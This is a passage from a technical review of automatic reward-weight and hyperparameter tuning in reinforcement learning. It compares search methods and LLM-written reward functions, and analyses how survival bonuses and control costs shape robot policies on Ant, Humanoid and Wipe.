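where *F* is a step size. It then mixes some entries of *v* with those of an existing member, and the new candidate replaces that member if it scores better. If *b* and *c* differ mainly in their survival weight, the candidate moves mainly along that weight. As the members become more alike, the steps shrink.

HyperBand controls how long each configuration trains, trying many briefly and promoting the better ones to longer runs. Dierkes and colleagues used runs of a ninth, a third and all of the baseline's training steps. For SAC on Humanoid, these are about 0.58, 1.75 and 5.24 million steps. At each length, they scored a configuration by its average over three runs with different seeds.

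Each search used as many steps as 133 full-length runs for PPO and 80 for SAC. On Humanoid, this took about 36 hours with PPO and 60 with SAC. Dierkes and colleagues repeated each search five times, then retrained each winning configuration with ten new seeds, so a lucky run could still win a search but not inflate the reported score.

Short runs can be misleading, because weights that lead to slow learning may score poorly after a ninth of the training and still end up best. Faust and colleagues found that their tuned rewards reached peak performance only very late in training with SAC on Ant and Humanoid Standup, and with PPO on Humanoid. A search that evaluated those rewards early might have discarded them.

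The designer also has to set the search range. Dierkes and colleagues let each weight vary from zero to the next power of ten above its default, so Humanoid's distance and survival weights could reach 10 and its force weight could reach 1. They reasoned that practitioners usually know roughly how important each term is, but not the exact ratios between terms. Because weights could not be negative, the search could remove a term but not turn a penalty into a bonus.

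Other searches tested how much DEHB's choice of weights mattered by picking the reward weights at random and using DEHB only for the hyperparameters. Choosing the weights with DEHB gave better results in most comparisons, though often only slightly. For SAC on Humanoid, the medians were 6,033 with DEHB's weights, 5,913 with random weights and 4,881 with the default weights. The difference between DEHB and random weights was not statistically significant, and much of the gain over the default in that case seems to come from varying the weights at all.

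### Why weights and hyperparameters need a joint search

Dierkes and colleagues mapped the interaction between weights and hyperparameters in LunarLander, a small task in which a simulated probe must land on a platform. The external score is the landing time, so lower is better. Each map paired one reward weight (distance, velocity or tilting) with one PPO hyperparameter (the learning rate, the discount factor or λ), using 100 values of each and averaging the results over ten seeds. λ sets how much PPO's estimate of an action's value depends on observed rewards rather than on its own predictions.

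The best distance weight changed a lot with the hyperparameters, and the best velocity weight changed somewhat. The best tilting weight stayed near zero almost everywhere, so that term hardly mattered. Some ranges of the reward weights gave poor results at every value of the paired hyperparameter. The best discount factor and the best λ also changed with the distance weight, but the best learning rate barely did.

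The appropriate weight for a reward term can depend on the discount factor. In Humanoid, an agent that falls early loses discounted survival bonuses worth about 167 points at a discount factor of 0.97, but 500 points at 0.99. This triples the loss from a fall, though no weight has changed. To keep the loss the same, the designer would have to cut the survival weight from 5 to about 1.7.

The region of successful settings for the distance weight in LunarLander was not convex, so a setting halfway between two good ones could fail. When the region has this shape, tuning the weights first and the hyperparameters afterwards is risky, because the search can stop at a combination that changing either one alone doesn't improve, even when changing both together would.

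The maps are limited because they vary only two parameters and keep the rest at their defaults. The best settings found in the full LunarLander searches often lay partly outside the maps' best regions. Dierkes and colleagues attribute this to the other parameters, which could also change in those searches.

A joint search covers a much larger space, but it took little extra computation in the experiments. With SAC, it matched the better of the two separate searches after using about a third of its budget, or two thirds in the Wipe search with a variance penalty. Its final scores matched or beat those of the separate searches except with PPO on Ant.

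These results also qualify the 2019 finding that tuning rewards works better than tuning hyperparameters. In the later experiments, tuning only the hyperparameters beat tuning only the reward weights for PPO on both robots, while tuning only the weights did better for SAC on Humanoid. The two studies used different simulators and default settings, so neither ordering is likely to hold in general.

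The best weights may also depend on the learning algorithm. When Faust and colleagues searched for reward weights on Humanoid with distance as the external score, the winning distance weight was about 15 times the survival weight with SAC but only about 4 times with PPO. Each ratio comes from a single winning set of weights, so some of the gap may be chance.

### Separating the weights from the reward scale

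SAC is sensitive to the size of the reward, which complicates the search. Raising the distance weight changes the balance between the terms, but it also makes the whole reward larger, which weakens the incentive to explore. If the score improves, the search results don't show which change was responsible.

Dierkes and colleagues therefore normalised the weights before training:

$$w' = \lVert\hat{w}\rVert_1\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_1}$$

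ŵ is the list of default weights, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. Humanoid's default weights add up to 6.35. If the search tries 8 for distance, 4 for survival and 0.7 for force, the total is 12.7, so the formula halves them to 4, 2 and 0.35. The search chooses the reward scale α separately, between 0 and 10. Normalising also removes duplicates, because otherwise doubling every weight and halving α would give the same reward.

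A comparison search without normalisation fixed α at 1 and let the weights themselves grow, up to 25 for Ant's distance and survival terms. For SAC on Ant, the joint search scored 8,199 with normalised weights and 7,625 without. The gap was smaller when only the reward changed (7,927 with normalisation and 7,741 without). On Humanoid, normalisation gave a slightly higher median, but the difference was not significant.

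The size of the reward can still vary after normalisation because the terms have different units. If the total weight of 6.35 went to survival, an upright Humanoid would earn 6.35 points per step. If it all went to distance, a robot running at 6 metres per second would earn about 38. Changing the ratios can therefore still affect exploration, though probably less than without normalisation.

Anyone who reuses the published weights should check whether they are already normalised. The best SAC weights for Ant add up to 2.5, as the formula requires. The Humanoid weights add up to 11.5, so they probably haven't been normalised.

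### Variance penalties and validation environments

A designer may want more from the outer loop than a high average. A robot that usually runs far but sometimes falls at once can have a good mean score and still be unusable. Dierkes and colleagues tested a second outer objective that subtracts the standard deviation σ across episodes:

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{penalised}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[o(\tau)\right] - \sigma_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[o(\tau)\right]$$

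Suppose one policy averages 6,000 with a standard deviation of 900, and another averages 5,700 with a standard deviation of 100. The first ranks higher under the plain objective. The penalised objective subtracts the standard deviation, giving 5,100 and 5,600, so the second ranks higher. The penalty affects only the choice between configurations and is not part of the agent's own reward.

With PPO on Ant, the penalty cut the relative variation from 12% to 6% and slightly reduced the average distance. On Wipe, it made the policies no steadier. The penalty measures variation between episodes of one trained policy, which is little guide to whether another training run with the same weights would succeed. Averaging over three seeds partly accounts for the risk that another run would fail. The penalty also penalizes unusually good episodes as much as unusually bad ones, and its strength is another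 weight to choose.

A policy can also be steady in one simulator and fail on a robot with different mass or friction. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring the outer score in other environments. Its method, GERS, first trains an ordinary policy in a single environment, and this policy is both the baseline and the starting point. The outer loop then proposes a coefficient for each component of the robot's state and action, and these coefficients define a linear shaping term that is added to the reward. The inner loop trains with that term in the original environment.

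The outer loop scores each resulting policy by its average unshaped return in a fixed set of 25 validation environments with different physical parameters. Separate test environments, which the search never uses, measure how well the final policy generalises. The external score is still the benchmark's standard return, so GERS tunes for transfer to new physics rather than a simpler goal such as distance.

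The search algorithm is a variant of CMA-ES, which draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. It needs only one total score per validation episode, so it can be used when the owner of an environment will report a score but won't share recordings. Usaratniwart and colleagues found that GERS beat the ordinary policy on unseen test environments and performed about as well as domain randomisation, which trains the agent directly in many varied environments. Domain randomisation had full access to all the training and validation environments, while GERS could train in only one.

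### Changing the weights during training

The Gaussian-process, DEHB and GERS searches treat training as a black box that turns weights into a score. Gradient-based methods instead estimate how a small change in the weights would alter the trained policy. Yujing Hu and colleagues used such a method in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), where the outer loop sets how much to use a shaping reward that may be partly wrong.

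Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, combine gradient updates with occasional jumps to new weights. In their method, MORSE, a small neural network outputs the reward weights, which can vary with the robot's state. Let φ be the parameters of that network, ψ the parameters of the policy, *G* the shaped return and *J* the external score. The weights affect *J* only through the policy, so the chain rule gives

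$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}\,\frac{d\psi}{d\phi}, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{d\phi} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}G\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\psi\phi}G$$

The first factor describes how the score responds to the policy, which standard reinforcement-learning methods can estimate. The second describes how the trained policy responds to the weights. When training has converged, the slope of *G* with respect to ψ is zero. After a small change in the weights, the policy must move enough to bring the slope back to zero, and solving for that movement gives the formula. For a neural network, inverting the matrix takes too much computation, so Xie and colleagues approximate the inverse with the first few terms of a series. They advise skipping the update if the series diverges.

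The external score normally stays out of the inner loop, but MORSE includes the sparse task reward as a term in its weighted reward. Its outer update also requires the gradient of that task reward over the agent's own episodes.

The gradient carries no information when the agent never succeeds. Xie and colleagues showed this on a version of Cart Pole in which the cart must also move to the right. The best weights from a grid search gave a success rate of about 50%. Gradient updates alone reached 30%, and adding a random reset of the weights after every five updates raised the rate to 50%.

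MORSE makes these resets selective. If the success rate has stopped improving, it resets the reward weights with probability 1 − *P*, where *P* is the current success rate. A policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes has a 20% chance of a reset at that point. MORSE chooses the new weights from a large random sample, preferring ones unlike those already tried. To measure the difference, it trains one network to imitate another, fixed network on the weights it has used so far. Where the imitation is poor, the weights are probably unlike those already tried. After changing the weights, MORSE also resets the part of the network that chooses actions, so that behavior learned under the old weights doesn't limit exploration.

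Xie and colleagues tested MORSE on eight tasks, including one with a robot dog and a nine-term reward, but not on Ant or Humanoid. It outperformed gradient updates alone and came close to hand-tuned weights. However, the comparison favours the hand-tuned weights. For the three MuJoCo tasks, the researchers based the success criteria on the behaviour of a policy trained with the default weights, so that this policy would succeed more than 90% of the time, which left MORSE little room to do better.

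The evidence that jumping to new weights helps is stronger than the evidence that favoring unfamiliar weights helps further. On 30 artificial test functions, MORSE averaged 0.873 out of 1, compared with 0.659 for gradient updates alone. When MORSE sampled new weights at random instead of favoring unfamiliar ones, it still averaged 0.840, a small drop given how widely the results varied. In the robot tasks, favoring unfamiliar weights made little difference on the one-legged Hopper but sped up the search on the two-legged Walker2d.

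The interval between jumps matters for much the same reason as DEHB's short runs. If MORSE jumps too often, it discards good weights before the policy has adapted to them, and if it jumps too rarely, it tries only a few regions before the training budget runs out.

Weights found under easy conditions can also carry over to harder ones. Xie and colleagues ran MORSE eight times on a simulated quadcopter while varying only the target position. They then trained new policies with each resulting set of weights while also varying the mass and the starting pose. The results were comparable to those with the hand-tuned reward.

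### Reward code written by language models

Changing the weights can't add a term the designer forgot. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a large language model write the whole reward function as a short program. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it, the model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of candidate functions. The system trains a policy with each and keeps the function whose policy has the best task score. It then sends the model a summary of how each term's value changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

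The outer objective stays the same, but the search now covers programs as well as numbers. The summary also gives the outer loop more information than one score per run. For example, if the reward term for reaching a button rises while the term for pressing it stays at zero, the model has a hint about what to change. In one round on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight functions, which led to policies with success rates from 0% to 89%.

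Several later systems handle a reward's structure and its numerical parameters separately. R\* builds some new candidates by inserting a term from one reward into another, and refits the numerical parameters using comparisons between stretches of behaviour. RF-Agent arranges candidates in a search tree and gives the language model separate instructions for changing the structure and the weights. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues train an optimiser that assembles reward functions from small building blocks. They argue that evolutionary searches fail to capture how changing a reward's structure affects performance.

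These systems are hard to compare from their original papers, which used different language models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that divides each system into the same stages: writing rewards, checking the code, training policies, evaluating them and selecting a winner. BIRD implements 14 published methods as settings of one program, so methods with a design choice in common run the same code for it.

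The BIRD paper compares six of the methods on 21 robot tasks, which don't include Ant or the standard Humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all the methods used the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks. Five of the methods generated eight candidates in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies. The sixth, CARD, generated one candidate at a time and used about a tenth as many training steps.

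More rounds brought diminishing returns. According to BIRD, this is probably because most of the generated functions are weighted sums and later rounds mostly tune their coefficients. After the first round, then, the language model does much the same job as the Gaussian process in AutoRL, but it uses far fewer trials and has information about the individual terms.

A separate experiment with Eureka held the total at 16 candidate reward functions and varied how many the model wrote per round. This made little difference on seven of ten manipulation tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 in one round did worst, so feedback from earlier runs helped there.

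The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping and overall scale. The distance is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the manipulation tasks, Eureka's rewards stayed at about 0.2, and no method's average distance rose by more than 0.06 over five rounds. This is consistent with small adjustments but doesn't prove them, because a reward can change a lot while staying equally far from a reference. Closeness to the benchmark's reward was also almost uncorrelated with the benchmark score, so a search can improve the policy without rediscovering the published weights.

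REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of candidate rewards, was the strongest of the six methods on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, a set of whole-body tasks for a different simulated humanoid. The other five methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers then tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped: a four-turn history of earlier attempts, summarised feedback, selection by task success, and evaluating the checkpoint with the highest return under its own shaped reward. They also built two new methods by adding five simple choices to an existing one, RDA, and these ranked first and second overall. The two differ only in how they select candidates. ERA-S uses a numerical score, while ERA-U uses a vision-language model's rating of images from the episode.

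The rankings don't always show how well a method optimises an external score. On the manipulation tasks, the methods that select candidates by a numeric score used the success rate, which was also the reported score. On the MuJoCo tasks, they selected candidates by the default shaped return, but the reported score was a physical quantity such as forward displacement. For Hopper, the default return includes a survival bonus and a control cost, so a search could keep one reward even though another candidate's policy hopped farther.

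## Ant and Humanoid measured on both scores

Dierkes and colleagues checked for this kind of mismatch in their 2024 experiments by re-evaluating the policies from each search under the benchmark's default weights. Almost every set-up therefore has both an external score and a default shaped return.

The table compares the two. The external score is distance for the walking robots and the amount of dirt removed for Wipe, where the maximum is 142. Each figure is the median across five searches, using the median of ten retrained agents for each search. The percentages show how much a policy's result varies between episodes (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

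| Task and algorithm | What the search tuned | External score | Default shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | Nothing | 4,196 (<1%) | 10,016 (<1%) |
| | Weights | 4,464 (<1%) | 10,256 (<1%) |
| | Hyperparameters | 4,826 (1%) | 10,850 (2%) |
| | Both | 5,433 (7%) | 11,599 (7%) |
| Humanoid, SAC | Weights | 5,284 (11%) | 10,509 (11%) |
| | Hyperparameters | 4,881 (18%) | 10,317 (19%) |
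| | Both | 6,033 (12%) | 12,141 (11%) |
| Ant, PPO | Nothing | 6,785 (16%) | 7,293 (17%) |
| | Weights | 6,706 (17%) | 7,235 (18%) |
| | Hyperparameters | 8,111 (14%) | 8,379 (17%) |
| | Both | 8,049 (12%) | 8,254 (16%) |
| Ant, SAC | Weights | 7,927 (32%) | 7,600 (34%) |
| | Hyperparameters | 8,282 (21%) | 8,169 (25%) |
| | Both | 8,199 (23%) | 7,717 (28%) |
| Wipe, SAC | Nothing | 101 (24%) | 108 (38%) |
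| | Weights | 108 (24%) | 77 (57%) |
| | Hyperparameters | 132 (10%) | 134 (20%) |
| | Both | 136 (8%) | 127 (25%) |

A rough measure of agreement is how often the two scores rank a pair of set-ups the same way. Each combination of robot and algorithm has seven tuned results, including those from the searches with random weights and the searches with a variance penalty, which makes 21 pairs. The scores agree on 40 of 42 pairs on Humanoid and 35 of 42 on Ant, across the two algorithms, but on only 14 of 21 on Wipe. Some disagreements are trivial, such as one on Ant where the returns differ by a single point.

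Dierkes and colleagues compared the best set-up in each group with every other tuned set-up in that group to separate real differences from noise, using all 50 retrained agents for each set-up. Their statistical model accounts for the shared settings of the ten agents from each search. The p-values are probably somewhat too small, because the procedure discards the points that fit the model worst before running the test. The test also leaves out the untuned baselines, so no p-value applies to a change from the baseline.

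### Humanoid

With PPO, tuning reward weights and hyperparameters jointly raised Humanoid's distance from 4,196 to 5,433 and its default return from 10,016 to 11,599. The four PPO set-ups rank the same on both scores, and joint tuning beat each of the separate searches on both, with every p-value below 0.000001. The SAC results show the same pattern, with joint tuning again clearly beating the separate searches on both scores.

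The two scores could have disagreed, because the outer loop never used the default return and the joint search could choose weights far from the default ones. A policy tuned for distance could have fallen more often or used much more force, and either would have lowered its default return.

The relative gain is smaller on the default return (16%) than on distance (29%). About half of the baseline's return was survival bonus, and a robot that already stays up for the whole episode can't earn more of it.

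PPO gained the extra distance but behaved less steadily, with the variation between episodes rising from under 1% to 7%. The variance penalty removed most of this variation without reducing the distance, giving a median of 5,485 with a variation of 1%. With SAC, the penalty cut the variation in distance from 12% to 1%, and the median distance rose slightly, from 6,033 to 6,103.

### Splitting the default return into its parts

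Dierkes and colleagues don't report how much of each return came from distance, survival and force. A rough split is possible with simple arithmetic on their medians. If a robot stays upright for all 1,000 steps, its survival bonus is 5,000 on Humanoid and 1,000 on Ant. Adding the distance part and subtracting the reported return leaves a remainder:

$$R_{\text{Humanoid}} = 1.25\,D + 5{,}000 - J_{\text{default}}, \qquad R_{\text{Ant}} = D + 1{,}000 - J_{\text{default}}$$

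If the robot never falls, the remainder is the force cost.

| Set-up | Distance part | Full survival bonus | Default return | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO, untuned | 5,245 | 5,000 | 10,016 | 229 |
| Humanoid, PPO, both tuned | 6,791 | 5,000 | 11,599 | 192 |
| Ant, SAC, hyperparameters tuned | 8,282 | 1,000 | 8,169 | 1,113 |
| Ant, SAC, both tuned | 8,199 | 1,000 | 7,717 | 1,482 |

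On Humanoid with PPO, the return grew by 1,583 points between the first row and the second, and almost all of that gain, 1,546 points, came from extra distance. The remainder is also small in the other PPO searches, between 151 and 324 points. Once falls are rare, the survival bonus is nearly constant and the force cost is minor, so the default return varies with distance.

These figures are approximate for two reasons. First, medians don't add up exactly, because the agent with the median distance may not be the one with the median return. For example, in the SAC searches with a variance penalty on Humanoid, the median variation is 1% for distance but 8% for the default return. A single policy is unlikely to show both, because a robot that covers nearly the same distance every time rarely falls.

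Early falls are the other reason, because each missed survival bonus is counted in the remainder and looks like force cost. Suppose a Humanoid averages 5 metres per second and falls halfway through one episode in ten. Its distance is 5,000 in nine episodes and 2,500 in the tenth, a variation of about 16%. It misses an average of 50 upright steps per episode, which adds 250 points to the remainder. The SAC policies for Humanoid vary by 11% to 18% in the main table, so part of their larger remainders, 400 to 1,096 points, is probably lost survival bonus. PPO's smaller remainder of 192 points allows at most 38 missed steps per episode, even if the force cost were zero.

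The split also converts the disputed thresholds for a "solved" Humanoid into distances. With a remainder of about 200, a default return of 12,000 corresponds to a distance of about 5,760, and 13,000 to about 6,560. The thresholds from the Brax paper and the tutorial therefore differ by about 0.8 metres per second of average speed. LabChameleon, who had asked the developers about the thresholds, got returns of 12,100 to 12,400 from policies that ran with a basic arm swing. The jointly tuned SAC agents, at 12,141, fall in that range, while the median for PPO is slightly below 12,000.

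### Ant

On Ant, the two scores agree less closely, though with PPO they still move together. Tuning the weights alone left both slightly below the baseline, while tuning the hyperparameters raised distance by about 20% and the default return by 15%. The best PPO configuration in the study kept the default reward weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. Adding the weights to the hyperparameter search made both scores significantly worse, though by less than 2%.

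With SAC, tuning only the hyperparameters gave a distance of 8,282 and a default return of 8,169, while tuning the reward weights as well gave 8,199 and 7,717. The difference in distance is not statistically significant (p = 0.77), but the difference in default return is (p about one in a billion). The return of 7,717 is even below the untuned SAC baseline's 8,065. Someone who looked only at the default return would conclude that joint tuning had made performance worse, although the robots travelled about equally far.

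Greater force probably explains most of the drop in the default return. The return fell by 452 points, of which 83 came from the shorter distance and 369 from the larger remainder. Falls are unlikely to explain those 369 points. Ant earns a survival bonus of one point per step, so the robot would have to miss another 369 steps per episode. At more than 8 units of distance per step, that would shorten the distance by about 3,000 units, but the median distance dropped by only 83. At the default weight of 0.5, 369 points correspond to about 740 additional units of force per episode.

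The tuned weights fit this account. In the best SAC configuration, the distance weight is 2.253 and the force weight 0.109, so a unit of force costs as much as 0.048 units of distance. Under the default weights it costs 0.5, ten times as much. Consider a small change in gait that adds one unit of distance and five units of force:

default weights: 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5  
tuned weights: 2.253 × 1 − 0.109 × 5 = +1.71

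The change raises the return under the tuned weights but lowers it under the default ones. It also scores better on distance alone. The policy from this configuration travelled 8,469 units and earned a default return of 7,903, which is 187 units farther and 266 points less than the median for hyperparameter tuning. Dierkes and colleagues print only the best weights for each task, so the other four searches may have reached their results differently.

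On Humanoid, the best configurations from the searches penalize force slightly more, relative to the reward for distance, than the default weights do. The ratio of the force penalty's weight to the distance reward's weight is 0.08 by default, 0.10 in the best PPO configuration and 0.12 in the best SAC configuration. The tuned agents therefore had slightly more incentive to save force, which helps explain why their returns under the default weights kept pace with their distances.

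### Wipe and LunarLander

The two scores diverge most on Wipe. When the search tuned only the weights, the amount of dirt removed rose from 101 to 108, while the default return fell from 108 to 77. Neither change was tested for significance, and returns varied a great deal between episodes.

The comparison between joint tuning and hyperparameter tuning is firmer. Joint tuning removed more dirt (136 compared with 132) but earned a lower default return (127 compared with 134), and both differences are highly significant. On Ant and Humanoid, only one such reversal is statistically significant on both scores, and it is small. With PPO and the variance penalty on Ant, joint tuning gave a greater distance than hyperparameter tuning (7,923 compared with 7,842, p = 0.009) but a slightly lower default return (8,124 compared with 8,127, p = 0.04).

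Dierkes and colleagues attributed the split to the default reward. A robot that leaves some dirt and keeps the sponge on the table until the episode ends can collect more reward than one that cleans the table quickly. The jointly tuned policies cleaned quickly and so missed the extra reward.

Under the default weights, a robot can gain reward by lingering near dirt instead of wiping it. Wiping away a patch of dirt gives 50 points, contact with the table has a weight of 0.01, and closeness to the dirt gives up to 5 points at every step. A robot that holds the sponge near the last patch without wiping it can make up the missed 50 points in as few as ten steps, and an episode lasts up to 500. The bonus for a clean table offsets some of this gain. On these numbers, most of the reward for lingering would come from closeness to the dirt, and very little from contact. The reported returns are much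 smaller than these weights would produce, presumably because the simulator rescales the reward, but rescaling doesn't change which behaviour gets more reward.

Tuning can make lingering less worthwhile without removing the terms that reward it. In the best joint configuration, the wiping weight is 82.3 and the closeness weight is 7.745, almost the same ratio as in the default reward, and the contact weight is about 60 times higher than in the default. The discount factor may matter more. At its listed value of 0.83, one point per step forever is worth about 6 points. Lingering beside the last patch is then worth at most 49 points, counting both closeness and contact, while wiping it earns 82.3 at once. At a discount factor of 0.99, lingering would be worth up to about 830 points, far more than wiping. The undiscounted return of a full episode is still higher for a robot that lingers.

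This explanation is less complete for the agents with tuned weights and default hyperparameters. They removed only 108 of a possible 142, so many of their episodes can't have ended early with a clean table. Their default returns varied by 57% between episodes, more than in any other row of results. These agents may have spent less time close to the dirt than the baseline agents, or run into the penalties for collisions and excessive force more often. It is hard to say how much each contributed without a breakdown of the return by term.

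The problem is milder in LunarLander, where the default return improves along with the landing time, but only slightly. With SAC, joint tuning cut the landing time from 208 to 177 (15%), while the default return rose from 276 to 287 (4%). One likely reason is that the reward adds points for moving towards the platform and subtracts them for moving away. Much as with a potential-based term, the total of these points depends mainly on where the lander starts and ends, so a slow approach earns about as much as a quick one. A designer who compared policies by default return would have little reason to prefer the faster landing.

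One of the published LunarLander figures is probably a copying mistake. For joint tuning with PPO, the table of default returns lists 234 with a variation of 25%, which is identical to the entry for landing time, while the comparable default returns are all around 275 to 287.

### The 2019 cross-evaluation

Five years earlier, Faust and colleagues had compared the two scores differently. They ran their reward search twice for each task, once with a simple external score such as distance and once with the benchmark's default shaped return. They then evaluated each set of winning policies on both scores.

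The paper's best-known result is for Humanoid with SAC. When the target was distance, the agent from the reward search went nearly six times as far as the one from a hyperparameter search, a 489% improvement. The paper also reports a 64% improvement on Humanoid, apparently for PPO. The reward search led on all four tasks with SAC, but only on Humanoid and the two-legged Walker with PPO.

The later experiments showed no gain close to 489%. In the 2024 results with SAC, Humanoid agents with tuned weights went 8% farther than those with tuned hyperparameters, and with PPO they went 7.5% less far. The size of the 2019 ratio suggests that the agent with tuned hyperparameters had barely learned to walk. The SAC agents in 2019 trained for 2 million steps, compared with 5.2 million in 2024, and used a different simulator and implementation of the algorithm. Faust and colleagues also picked the best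 of up to 1,000 agents and don't report retraining the winners with new random seeds, which makes it more likely that luck affected their results. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study's comparison of the two scores in 2025 or 2026.

In the cross-evaluation on Humanoid, the agents tuned for distance went the farthest with both algorithms. On the other tasks, tuning for the simple score and tuning for the standard return gave comparable results on the simple score. When Faust and colleagues measured the standard return instead, the agents tuned for it came first in 13 of 16 conditions. They concluded that a designer can use a simple target and save much of the work of balancing several terms by hand. They didn't test the differences for significance, and the caption of the main comparison seems to swap the labels of the two scores, since the panels are described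 the other way round twice in the text.

On Ant, the winning weights from the search for distance penalize force less, relative to the reward for forward speed, than those from the search for the standard return, by a factor of about 7 with SAC and 1.5 with PPO. On Humanoid, they penalize force more with both algorithms. Dierkes and colleagues' later best SAC weights differ from the defaults in the same directions. Each 2019 ratio comes from a single winning agent, so the match could be coincidence, but it supports the view that Ant can travel farther by using more force and that Humanoid mostly can't.

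The clearest difference in behaviour appeared on Humanoid Standup, where the external score is the height the robot reaches. With SAC, the policy tuned for height rose steadily to a crouch just above kneeling and stayed there. The policy tuned for the standard return was the only one that stood up fully, but it then kept falling over and getting up again.

A likely explanation is that the standard reward gives credit for height throughout the episode, so a robot can make up for time on the floor with time at full height. For example, a robot that spends 60% of an episode at 1.4 metres and the rest at 0.2 metres has an average height of 0.92 metres, more than one that holds a crouch at 0.75 metres. The first robot therefore receives more reward for height, although neither has learned to stand up and remain standing.

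## How survival bonuses and control costs pull a policy off the task

A robot can also collect a high shaped return without attempting the task. A Humanoid that never moves or falls earns 5,000 points of survival bonus, minus a small control cost for holding its pose. The best tuned Humanoids earn more than 12,000, so standing still is far from the best policy. Training can still end at that policy, because a robot just starting to walk falls often, and a fall can lose more reward than its first slow steps earn.

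### The speed at which walking beats standing still

Suppose a walking Humanoid has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step. The episode stops after 1,000 steps at the latest, so the walker lasts on average

$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.995^{t} = \frac{1-0.995^{1000}}{0.005} \approx 199 \text{ steps}$$

At a speed of *v* metres per second, it earns 1.25*v* + 5 points per step. Ignoring the control cost, it beats the stander only if

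199 × (1.25*v* + 5) > 5,000, that is, if *v* > 16.1.

No human sprinter runs that fast. With a survival bonus of 1, the stander earns only 1,000 points, and the walker needs a speed of about 3.2 metres per second. Raising the distance weight to 6.25 instead would lower the required speed to the same level.

The required speed also drops quickly as the gait becomes steadier. With a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, the walker lasts 632 steps on average and needs only 2.3 metres per second to match the reward for standing still at the default bonus of 5. A steady walker therefore easily earns more than an agent that stands still, but the agent may first have to pass through a stage in which walking earns less.

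### The survival bonus as a fine for falling

These totals count every step equally, while most learning algorithms discount later rewards. Let *c* be the survival bonus, and suppose the robot falls after *N* upright steps. Its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{N}\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The second part is a penalty of *c*/(1 − γ), discounted according to when the fall happens. Replacing the bonus with this penalty would give the same ranking. For Humanoid at a discount factor of 0.97, the penalty is about 167 points before discounting.

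The formula assumes that an episode without a fall would go on forever. The 1,000-step limit breaks this assumption if the algorithm treats reaching it like a fall, with no reward to come. Many implementations instead add the estimated value of continuing from the last state. Reda and colleagues tested this correction in 2020 and found that it improved learning significantly, particularly on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the time limit more readily.

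The fine makes it easy to compare walking with standing under discounting. If *p* is the chance of falling at each step, the walker pays an average of γ*pc*/(1 − γ) per step in fines and earns the distance weight times its speed. It comes out ahead if

$$v > \frac{w_{\text{healthy}}}{w_{\text{dist}}}\cdot\frac{\gamma\,p}{1-\gamma}$$

For the walker with a 0.5% chance of falling, the default weights then require a speed of 0.65 metres per second at a discount factor of 0.97, 2.0 at 0.99 and 4.0 at 0.995. The last of these discount factors is the default in Faust and colleagues' PPO experiments. Without discounting, the same robot needed 16 metres per second. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to later bonuses, so it has less reason to avoid the risk of walking. The same survival weight can therefore discourage walking under one algorithm but not another.

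### Random search that learned to stand

Algorithms that don't discount future rewards are the most exposed to this trap. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used one such algorithm, Augmented Random Search (ARS). Its policies are linear, so each action is a weighted sum of the observed values. ARS picks random changes to the policy's parameters, runs one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted, and moves the parameters towards the versions with the higher total reward.

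On robots with a survival bonus, ARS found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues describe these policies as likely local optima, meaning that no small change improves them. The bonus steers the search away from policies that fall early, but the search has to try some of those to find one that walks. Mania and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's designers added the bonus to help policies that choose actions at random, which move constantly and need an incentive to keep their balance. A deterministic policy can instead stay upright by holding a pose.

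Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus during training and used the default reward only to evaluate the finished policies. ARS then found Humanoid policies with an average default return above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. For a robot that never falls, 5,000 points of that return come from the bonus, even though ARS trained without it.

Removing the survival bonus did not make training reliable. In a test with 100 random seeds, Augmented Random Search (ARS) succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on the two-legged Walker2d. Some Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion.

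The standing policy also undermined a common way of reporting results. Researchers often counted the episodes an algorithm needed to reach a set return on Humanoid, and earlier papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280. A robot can reach 2,500 by standing still for half an episode. Reaching 5,280 requires only 280 points more than standing still for a full episode, which corresponds to an average speed of about 0.22 metres per second, or 3.4 metres in a 15-second episode. A robot that stands until the end and then topples forward earns slightly more than 5,000. Mania and colleagues therefore used a threshold of 6,000, which a robot that never falls reaches at about 0.8 metres per second.

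### When the bonus is too small

Reda and colleagues tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on the PyBullet version of Walker2D. They trained ten agents with each bonus using TD3, an off-policy algorithm that resembles SAC but learns a deterministic policy. They evaluated all the agents without the bonus so that a larger bonus couldn't inflate the score.

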